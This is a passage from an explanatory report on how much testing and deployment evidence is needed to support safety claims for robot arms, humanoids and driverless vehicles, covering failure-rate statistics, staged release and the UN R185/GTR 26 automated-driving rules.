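| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The Leeds claim needs 2,995 clean picks. At one pick a minute, that takes about 50 hours, which the company could complete in about a week.

If the arm makes one or more contacts, the company needs a longer test. With k contacts in N picks, its confidence that the true rate is below p is

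1 − Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i picks out of N. Setting this to 95% for a rate of one in 1,000 gives the following requirements.

| Unacceptable contacts | Picks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,742 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

One contact therefore raises the required number of picks by 58%. If the company stops at 2,995 picks with one contact, it can claim only that the arm makes fewer than about one contact per 630 picks.

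Extending the 2,995-pick test to 4,742 picks only when a contact occurs gives a bad arm a better chance of passing. An arm that makes exactly one contact per 1,000 picks would pass the original test 5% of the time, but about 7.6% of the time with the extension, and further extensions would raise that figure again. The company should choose the rule in advance, for example 4,742 picks with one contact allowed. The longer test is also less likely to fail a good arm. An arm that makes one contact per 10,000 picks has a 92% chance of passing it, compared with 74% for the 2,995-pick test.

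These figures assume that nobody changes the arm after a contact. In practice, engineers would want to fix the cause. The repaired arm is a new configuration, so the company has to start counting again for any behaviour the repair could have affected.

A rate just under one unacceptable contact in 1,000 picks would still allow more than one a day if the arm works day and night at one pick a minute, because it would make 1,440 picks a day. That might be tolerable if the contacts only scuff cartons, but not if they injure people. To show that the arm makes fewer than one such contact a year, the company would need about 1.6 million picks without one, or three years of continuous work.

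### Choosing which picks to test

The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble the job. Bloomfield and Rushby call valid statistical testing demanding even at one failure in 1,000. Testers must draw cases at random from the real operating profile, reproduce the real surroundings and judge each result correctly. They must also have reason to think that the future will resemble the past. If the arm misses workers when low sun shines into its camera, 2,995 picks over a few cloudy days would not test for that fault.

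Testers can save time by running dangerous cases more often than they occur in normal use. Suppose someone is within reach in 1% of picks, and only those picks can lead to contact with a person. A sample of 2,995 ordinary picks includes about 30 with someone within reach. The company could instead run 29 trials with a dummy within reach. If none leads to contact, the trials support a claim that the contact rate in that situation is below 10%, so the rate over all picks is below 10% of 1%, or one in 1,000. This takes half an hour instead of 50 hours. But the result depends on the 1% figure. If people are really within reach in 10% of picks, the same 29 trials support only a claim of fewer than one contact in 100 picks.

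*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment, describes a more general method. After each test, a statistical model updates its estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the testers run more tests near that boundary. They also test some ordinary cases in case the model is wrong. They then weight each result by how likely its conditions are in normal operation relative to how likely they were to be chosen for testing. In case studies of a car following another and a drone holding its height, this method gave tighter limits on the failure rate than ordinary random testing. DNV notes that the limits still depend on a realistic test setup and an accurate description of normal operation.

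### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

For the most serious accidents, the required number of trials is too large to run. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, where the target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need more than a century.

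In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

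That is the best case, in which nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than people.

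Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and Waymo had logged roughly 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, so 275 million looks attainable. But a company collects most of those miles after releasing its cars to the public, and it updates the software as they accumulate. The total therefore isn't a test of the version now on the road or a test done before release.

Airliners can still meet their target because testing isn't the only evidence for them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first examine the design and construction to gain confidence that the system has few or no faults. Without that confidence, n hours of testing without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. If engineers are already 95% confident that there are no faults, the same test makes another 10n hours without a failure likely. Nobody can yet examine a large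 learned model this way. For very rare injuries, the Leeds company would therefore have to rely on simpler parts that engineers can examine, such as the force limiter.

### How a clean local record can mislead

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a record without harm may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or luck. If the Leeds arm completed its 2,995 clean picks with someone within reach in only 60 of them, those 60 would rule out only contact rates above about 5% when someone is within reach. The record would therefore support a much weaker claim if people later came within reach more often.

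A new robot arm can look better than it is because people are cautious with it. In the first weeks, staff may keep well clear of it, and supervisors may send awkward cartons to be packed by hand. The company can detect this by logging how close people come to the arm, how fast it moves and which cartons are packed by hand. If these change after the pilot, the pilot record covers an easier job than the one the arm does now.

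A supervisor can also hide the arm's errors, as in supervised driving. If the supervisor stopped the arm 12 times during the 2,995 picks, each time just before it would have hit someone, the record could support a claim about the arm with its supervisor, but not about the arm alone.

The company can estimate how much missing reports weaken the result. If staff report only half of all unacceptable contacts, the company needs twice as many picks without a report, or 5,990, to support the same claim. Underreporting is a realistic concern even where the law requires reports. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for American drivers, but estimate that the true figure is nearer 103.

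Finally, engineers may choose trials that favour the arm without meaning to, such as runs on dry days with new cartons and their most experienced colleague standing by. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents in digital and physical settings, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that one completed run can show that a system can do something but reveal little about rare failures. The company should set the schedule in advance, choose cartons and shifts at random, and count every trial it starts.

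### The Mercedes-Benz pilot

Google DeepMind's factory trial provides strong local evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a new version of the company's robot model and reported that humanoids running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots worked on active lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. DeepMind described the work as a pilot.

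These were real robots handling real parts in working factories, so the result counts as deployed evidence that the robots can do this job. Someone who wanted to claim that they work safely beside people would need several more facts:

- The number of attempts. With 48 successes in 50, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 86% to 99%. With 960 in 1,000, it is about 95% to 97%.
- What counted as one attempt. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, and brackets fail independently, a robot would fill only about 66% of ten-bracket trays correctly.
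- The four outcomes. The safe-success rate can't exceed 96%, but it could be lower. A failure might be a bracket in the wrong slot or a bracket dropped on someone's hand, and some of the successes might have involved unsafe movements.
- The part that people played. An assessor would want to know how close they came, how often they stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.
- The exact configuration. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, the model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands. The factory would need to measure that delay, test what the robot does when the connection drops, and record which model version issued each command.

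Infobae notes that in DeepMind's own evaluations, the rate at which robots completed tasks safely also rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. An assessor can't use these figures without the starting rates. If 43% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 72%, or from 65% to about 93%. A claim about Kecskemét would also need the same measurement taken there.

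The 4% of attempts that fail matter for safety even if each failure is harmless, because somebody may have to reach into the robot's workspace whenever it can't correct the problem itself. At one attempt a minute, the robot would fail more than twice an hour. UA.News reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the remaining gap to be difficult to close.

### When evidence expires

A robot arm in a warehouse keeps changing after engineers test it, so their results may no longer apply. Srivastava's R-BED method deals with this through an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry links a claim to its test and records the test's configuration, conditions and date, along with an owner and a review date. An entry can also have a fixed expiry date, and permission to operate can't outlast the evidence it depends on.

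The register lists the components that each piece of evidence depends on and classifies each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. A table gives the default response when a component changes.

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

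Evidence marked "review" must be confirmed by a person as still holding. Evidence marked "retest" can support existing permission until a stated deadline, but it can't support a new decision until someone repeats the test. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports its claim, which becomes unresolved.

Srivastava designed the register for AI systems in general, and most of the components it lists are software, but it extends easily to a gripper. For example, the Leeds company might replace the arm's fingers with a heavier suction cup, which is a major change, and later install a minor model update.

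| Evidence | Depends on gripper | After the new gripper | Depends on model | After the model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 clean picks | Critical | Invalid | Critical | Retest |
| Contact-force measurements | Critical | Invalid | Relevant | Review |
| Emergency stopping distance | Relevant | Retest | Peripheral | No effect |
| Floor scanner's detection of workers | Peripheral | Review | Peripheral | No effect |

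The company keeps some of its evidence after each change, which is cheaper than starting again and more careful than carrying on as before. But it is hard to decide which changes are minor. A supplier may call an update minor because it changed little code, but a small amount of extra training can alter how a learned model moves in situations that nobody checked. Qin and colleagues warn that a robot may fail silently after an update, and suggest measuring how many of its action sequences still work. Until the company has run such a test, it would be safer to treat any change to the model as major. Srivastava also admits that the table doesn't cover a build-up of many small patches, and leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

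Frequent updates also limit which claims a company can keep supporting by testing. If a company updates the model every week, repeating the 2,995 picks each time would take about two days a week. The claim of fewer than one contact a year needs three years of picks without a contact, so a company that updated the model every month could never finish the test. It would have to base that claim on parts that rarely change, such as the force limiter.

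### Staged release and the circularity objection

A company can begin deployment without a high assurance level, even though a high level requires evidence from deployment. The rule would be circular if all deployment required a high level, but it limits only what the company may claim. The company can operate the arm at a low claimed level as long as something else protects people. It can then expand the arm's work in stages, where each stage supports a narrow claim that permits the next.

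| Stage in Leeds | What lets it begin | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell, with dummies and injected faults | The fence | The arm rarely moves dangerously, and the emergency stop rarely fails |
| One aisle, low speed, trained volunteers | Results from the cell and a tested force limiter | Fewer than one unacceptable contact per 1,000 slow picks |
| One aisle, normal speed, supervisor present | A clean slow stage, and stopping distances measured at normal speed | The same rate at normal speed |
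| Both aisles, all shifts | A clean third stage, and checks of the second aisle and night lighting | The same rate across the operating domain |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly recommends that operators expand what a system may do only as far as the evidence for failure detection, safe recovery and human control allows. Zhu and Cai present this as a rule of thumb, not a tested law.

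Suppose that in the early stages the company completes 299 clean picks in the cell and 299 successful emergency stops. It can conclude that dangerous movements occur in fewer than 1% of picks and that the stop fails in fewer than 1% of attempts. If the stop works as well in a real emergency as in the tests, fewer than one pick in 10,000 should end in an unacceptable contact. Over the 2,995 picks of the next stage, however, the chance of at least one such contact could still be as high as about one in four. The low speed and the force limiter therefore have to keep a contact from injuring the volunteers.

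Srivastava's rules for restricted operation reflect the same concern. Where an unproven claim could lead to severe harm, the company must name a tested control, outside the model, that keeps the harm from reaching people. Limiting the hours or the number of robots is not enough. If the arm worked for only one hour a day, fewer people would be at risk, but anyone beside it during that hour would be in as much danger as before.

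Bloomfield and Rushby defend a version of staged release that they call bootstrapping. A fleet may eventually need to run for a billion hours without a catastrophe, but only a few machines operate in the first year, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. If the design already gives strong grounds for confidence, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can justify that first year. The first year's experience then helps justify the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, though he accepts it when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence. Koopman also objects that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the risk in every period must be acceptable on its own.

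Failures during a stage don't have to end the process, as long as the company reports and investigates them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even when the fleet keeps running and some repairs are imperfect.

Staged release fits the moderate version of the rule better than the strict one. A slow arm among volunteers is a different configuration from a fast arm among ordinary staff, so results from the slow stage are, strictly speaking, a record from another deployment. Under the strict version, results from earlier stages can help the company decide whether to proceed, but they don't count toward the level for normal operation. Under the moderate version, the company can count some of them by showing, for example, that stopping distances at normal speed match its predictions.

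The approach also needs a first stage in which a failure is tolerable. A warehouse arm has one, because the company can fence it in and slow it down. A humanoid that lifts patients out of bed can practise with a weighted dummy, but when it first lifts a real patient, neither a fence nor a power cut would prevent a fall. Its maker would need strong evidence from design analysis and dummy tests before that lift, and would have to show that this evidence applies to a person who may flinch, slip or grab the robot.

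## How driverless-vehicle regulation combines the kinds of evidence

In a staged release, someone has to decide when the evidence from one stage is enough to permit the next. For the Leeds arm, the company and its assessor mostly make that decision. For driverless cars, governments have specified how to combine declarations, simulations, physical tests and operating records, so road law is the most developed test of the rule about deployed evidence.

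On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), which have the same requirements. Both cover automated driving at SAE Level 3 and above, but not driver assistance, which other rules cover.

### When the UN rules take effect

The forum voted twice because two treaties govern vehicle rules, and their members only partly overlap. R185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. GTR 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a regulation under the 1958 Agreement binds the countries that apply it, while one under the 1998 Agreement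 is a template that each country may write into its own law.

R185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties six months to object. Unless at least 13 of them do, the Regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date than the notice implies, about a month after the vote.

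GTR 26 has no single starting date for carmakers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 Agreement should begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

### The audit, the safety case and the tests

The rules require a car to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", in the words of the draft GTR quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers. The rules don't set a fixed driving test for this standard. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

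The assessment begins with an audit of the company's safety management system, the procedures it uses to find hazards, decide whether software is ready and deal with incidents over the whole life of the driving system. Uber would have struggled with such an audit in 2018, since it had no safety division or formal safety plan. A good audit shows only that the company is organised to find problems, and its cars could still have faults such as braking too late.

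The company then submits a safety case for the driving feature. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by the testing-software firm Foretellix, quotes the main requirements. The company submitting the case must explain how it found its test scenarios, which have to include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a dead sensor. It must also choose a measure of coverage, meaning how completely the tests represent the conditions the car will meet, and set a target for it. The assessor may accept the case as robust only if the tests give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions in the intended area of operation, including conditions at and beyond the limits of the operational design domain.

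Foretellix sums this up by saying that miles driven are not evidence. This claim goes further than the paragraphs Foretellix quotes, since a company can achieve some of its coverage by driving. But driving 100,000 miles on the same motorway in sunny weather would add very little coverage.

The tests are run virtually, on a track and on real roads. The assessor checks whether together they cover enough to support the claims in the safety case, and can then order confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission paper from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor may choose scenarios for these confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and the tests may also be virtual.

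Unlike the weakest-link rule, combined coverage counts a scenario as covered whichever method is used to test it. Suppose a company lists 1,000 scenarios and tests 900 of them only in simulation, 80 on a track and 20 on the road. Its combined coverage is 100%, although it has physically tested only 10% of the scenarios. An assessor using the weakest-link rule would cap the level at the grade for transfer from the simulator to the road. The UN rules deal with transfer separately, by assessing whether the simulator is credible.

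### What simulation may establish

The credibility assessment covers the toolchain, which is the simulator together with the models and software around it. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes the duties in the draft GTR from a simulation supplier's viewpoint. The company must state the toolchain's purpose, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. It must also estimate numerical errors, review the results of validation tests and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft calls for quality in proportion to the risk and sets no fixed level of realism.

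| Question | What simulation can contribute | What still needs physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How does the car respond across many scenarios, including dangerous ones? | Results within the toolchain's documented scope | Track and road tests as part of the combined coverage |
| Do the assessor's own tests confirm the safety case? | Virtual tests within the same scope | Scenarios that the toolchain can't represent |
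| Does the simulator match the car? | Predictions to compare with measurements | The measurements |
| How does the car perform in service? | Reconstructions of incidents | Records from cars on the road |

A company therefore can't validate its car by simulation alone, but how much physical testing it needs is less clear. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft sets no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, yet goes into such detail that it covers the qualifications of individual simulation staff. Both complaints are fair. An assessor can easily check qualifications, but must judge whether 20 road tests are enough to support 900 simulated ones.

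This is close to the moderate version of the rule, since simulation counts only if the company has compared it with reality. But the company usually makes that comparison itself. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five methods for judging simulators, including NASA's standard and the European Commission's rules for automated vehicles, and concludes that they are "largely declarative", meaning they rely on what a model's maker reports about it and give others few ways to check. This is a particular weakness when a carmaker buys its models from outside suppliers. Simulation evidence that includes a credibility report could therefore still depend on a declaration.

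An assessor could reduce this problem by choosing track scenarios that the company hasn't seen and asking for the simulator's predictions before anyone runs the tests. Suppose the simulator predicts the stopping distance to within half a metre in all of 20 such tests. The assessor could then say with 95% confidence that its error would exceed half a metre in fewer than about 14% of similar scenarios. That is useful support for a claim about ordinary braking, but too weak for one about very rare collisions.

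### The ISO standard for simulators

In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme qualifies the environment's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

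Any of the three can go wrong on its own. A simulator of wet-road braking might perform badly because its tyre model is wrong. If its developers kept poor records of changes, a good result from March might not apply to the version in use in June. And a simulator that is accurate on wet asphalt could mislead testers who use it for ice.

The standard gives carmakers and authorities a common method for qualifying simulators. It can support the evidence for an R185 approval but does not replace the Regulation's own requirements. It qualifies only the simulator, so an excellent simulator may show that a car is dangerous. The car developer Wayve, which contributed to the standard, wants it extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

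Governments may also let simulation replace some physical tests in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reported that a workshop on the idea left issues open, including levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty and how large safety margins should be. These issues would matter more if a virtual test replaced a physical one than they do when both are part of the same safety case.

### Monitoring after approval

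Once the cars are in service, the maker has to keep monitoring them and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three layers of reporting in the draft GTR: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Each car must also store safety-related data. A June 2026 proposal to amend the GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

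These records would satisfy the strict version of the rule, but they arrive after approval. Until then, the authority has to rely on tests of the car and arguments about how far the results apply to daily use.

Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged, because a crash count means little without them. It also wants the reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was helping. Tesla's robotaxi reports, for example, don't show how often remote operators intervene.

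The Alliance for Automotive Innovation is more worried about too many reports. Under the draft, an injury counts if it leads to "medical attention", which could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. A light bump could also damage a sensor, so that the car needs towing. The Alliance prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing crash reporting order. Higher thresholds would save work, but only minor events are common enough to show a change within a few months.

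The European Commission has studied whether near misses could give earlier warning. A paper in GlobalAutoRegs tested simple indicators on driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision with a score of 0.832. The score is the chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are good results, but the recordings come from human drivers, and a driverless car might keep a generous distance and still fail to recognise a stopped school bus.

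### Approval in one country, driving in another

The 1958 Agreement departs furthest from the strict rule, which gives no credit to a record from another deployment. A car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Suppose Germany approves a car that its maker tested mainly on German roads, and the maker then sells it in Japan, where traffic keeps to the left. For Japan, most of the evidence is a record from another deployment, but under the treaty Japan is expected to recognise the approval based on it.

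The limits on the operating domain narrow this gap. The safety case has to cover the intended area of operation, so the German authority should not accept a claim about Japanese roads without evidence about them. National permission narrows the gap further. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that R185 does not automatically approve driverless vehicles for public roads, and that individual countries issue those approvals. A country could therefore accept the car's design and still decide where it may drive.

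The first of these protections relies on an authority that may know little about the roads where the car is used. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether authorities in countries that receive an approved car would also have the powers in one paragraph of the draft Regulation. The British representative replied that only the authority that granted the approval would have them, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has since listed mutual recognition among the provisions to review after adoption.

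Regulators may soon reuse evidence across vehicles as well as countries. In October 2026 British officials discussed approving a driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several carmakers. This would avoid repeating audits for every model. But a van has different brakes and blind spots from a small car, suppliers might withhold information, and it could be unclear who is responsible after a crash. The officials suggested sharing the safety management requirements but still validating the system in each vehicle, which is how the moderate version would divide the work.

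### Safety cases under self-certification

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so GTR 26 could work quite differently there even if NHTSA adopted it unchanged. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The carmaker would write and judge its own safety case before putting the car on the road, and NHTSA might examine the case only after something went wrong.

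The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to the safety case for another reason. American safety standards have to be objective and measurable, so that a maker can tell whether its vehicle complies. The Alliance argues that a safety case depends on the judgement of the people who write and read it, and that third-party review doesn't remove that subjectivity. It also objects to an absolute requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no driving system can overcome every hidden obstacle or the physics of braking.

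An outside review is useful for finding missing evidence in a safety case, even if it can't produce an exact level. Reviewers are much less likely to disagree about whether the case contains any night-time tests, for example, than about whether it is convincing. The two organisations also agree that nobody has yet defined how to measure a competent and careful driver.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year. Possible topics include safety cases and driverless deployment. Until a binding rule follows, a safety case that a company publishes in the United States is evidence that others may be able to check, but no federal official has to check it before the car goes on the road.

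R185 may have smaller gaps of its own. According to a British paper from September 2026, some of R185's requirements have no matching instructions for assessment. Some of these omissions may be drafting errors. But if an assessor has no instructions for checking a requirement, the maker's statement may be the only evidence that it has been met.

### Test miles in California and named roads in China

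California and China both permit driverless vehicles only in specified places, but California puts more emphasis on how much a company has driven, and China on where it may drive.

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that companies complete at least 50,000 miles with cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, at each testing stage before moving to the next. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains later changes to the rules, including a second round published for comment in January and February 2026.

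Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to reveal frequent problems but provides little evidence about injury risk. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A car that injured people at ten times that rate would still have a 68% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury, and about a 2% chance of completing 500,000. These figures assume that nobody intervenes, but in the first stage a safety driver would prevent many of the injuries. The mileage minimum therefore works best as an entry requirement, alongside records of what the car and driver did.

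The strict version of such a minimum would not count miles from other states. Under the moderate version, a truck company could use motorway miles from Arizona for similar desert motorways in California, after checking that the speeds, traffic and software match. That check is more useful than a state border, because desert roads on either side of the border resemble each other far more than they resemble a steep street in San Francisco. Even miles driven inside California can therefore come from conditions unlike those where the vehicle will operate.

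China's first conditional permits for Level 3 cars, which its industry ministry announced in December 2025, set much narrower limits. One covered a Changan car in congested traffic on named expressways in Chongqing, at up to 50 km/h. The other covered an Arcfox car on named expressways in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h.

A company can come close to satisfying the strict rule in a domain this small. If the permitted stretch is 30 kilometres long, a car that drives California's 50,000 miles there will pass every junction almost 2,700 times. The record will include most of the ordinary situations on that road, though perhaps not a rare flood or a lorry fire. It would provide very little evidence about the next expressway, which the permit doesn't cover.

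| | California | China's first Level 3 permits |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Stage of testing and approved area | Named roads and a maximum speed |
| Who handles failures | The system, once driverless | A user who must respond |
| What the limit does | Requires more evidence before the next permit | Narrows the claim that needs evidence |
| Main weakness | Miles may miss the hard situations | Every new road needs new permission |

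China may later combine these permits with the UN approach. Its representative said in January 2026 that the country was preparing a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

### Applying the vehicle rules to general-purpose robots

Much of the procedure for cars could work for other robots. An assessor can audit a humanoid's manufacturer, ask for a safety case, check whether the simulator matches the real robot, and require reports once the robot is in service. The ISO standard's developers already expect its principles to extend to ships and aircraft.

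Coverage is much harder to define for a general-purpose robot than for a driverless vehicle. Roads differ, but they share signs, lanes and rules about who goes first. Suppose a household robot can do 40 tasks with 100 kinds of object, on 10 floor surfaces and in 5 kinds of lighting. That gives 200,000 combinations, before counting people or pets. At one trial a minute, day and night, its maker would need 139 days to try each combination once. The maker could instead follow the Chinese approach and seek permission for a few tasks in a named type of room, but it could then claim less generality for the robot.

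Robots also lack a common human baseline. Even for cars, where governments count deaths and injuries per mile, carmakers and consumer groups say the standard of a careful human driver needs to be measured better. No comparable figure exists for how often a careful person hurts a child while clearing a table. A robot maker could pay people to do the same job under the same cameras and compare how many glasses the people and the robot break. That would work for common mishaps, but serious injuries would be too rare to compare.

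Choosing a safe response to a failure is also difficult. The UN rules expect a car that can't continue to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which often means stopping. The details matter even for a car. In the Cruise crash, the vehicle stopped and then dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. The draft GTR would have ruled out that manoeuvre, because it requires a car to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that help may be far away. Stopping can itself be dangerous for a humanoid, so the robot would need a different safe response for each task, and its maker would have to test them all.

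In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider special provisions for "end-to-end" driving, in which a single AI model does everything from seeing the road to deciding what to do. Its paper cites limited insight into the model's decisions, test results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. A vision-language-action model in a warehouse arm has much the same design and shares these problems, and road law as yet has no solution that robot regulators could adopt.

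The vehicle rules may be easiest to extend to delivery robots, which have one main task, travel on mapped routes and can usually stop without falling over. UN expert groups concluded that these robots and urban shuttles might need a vehicle category of their own in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A delivery robot's maker would still have to show what the robot does when it fails halfway across a road or stops where a wheelchair user needs to pass.
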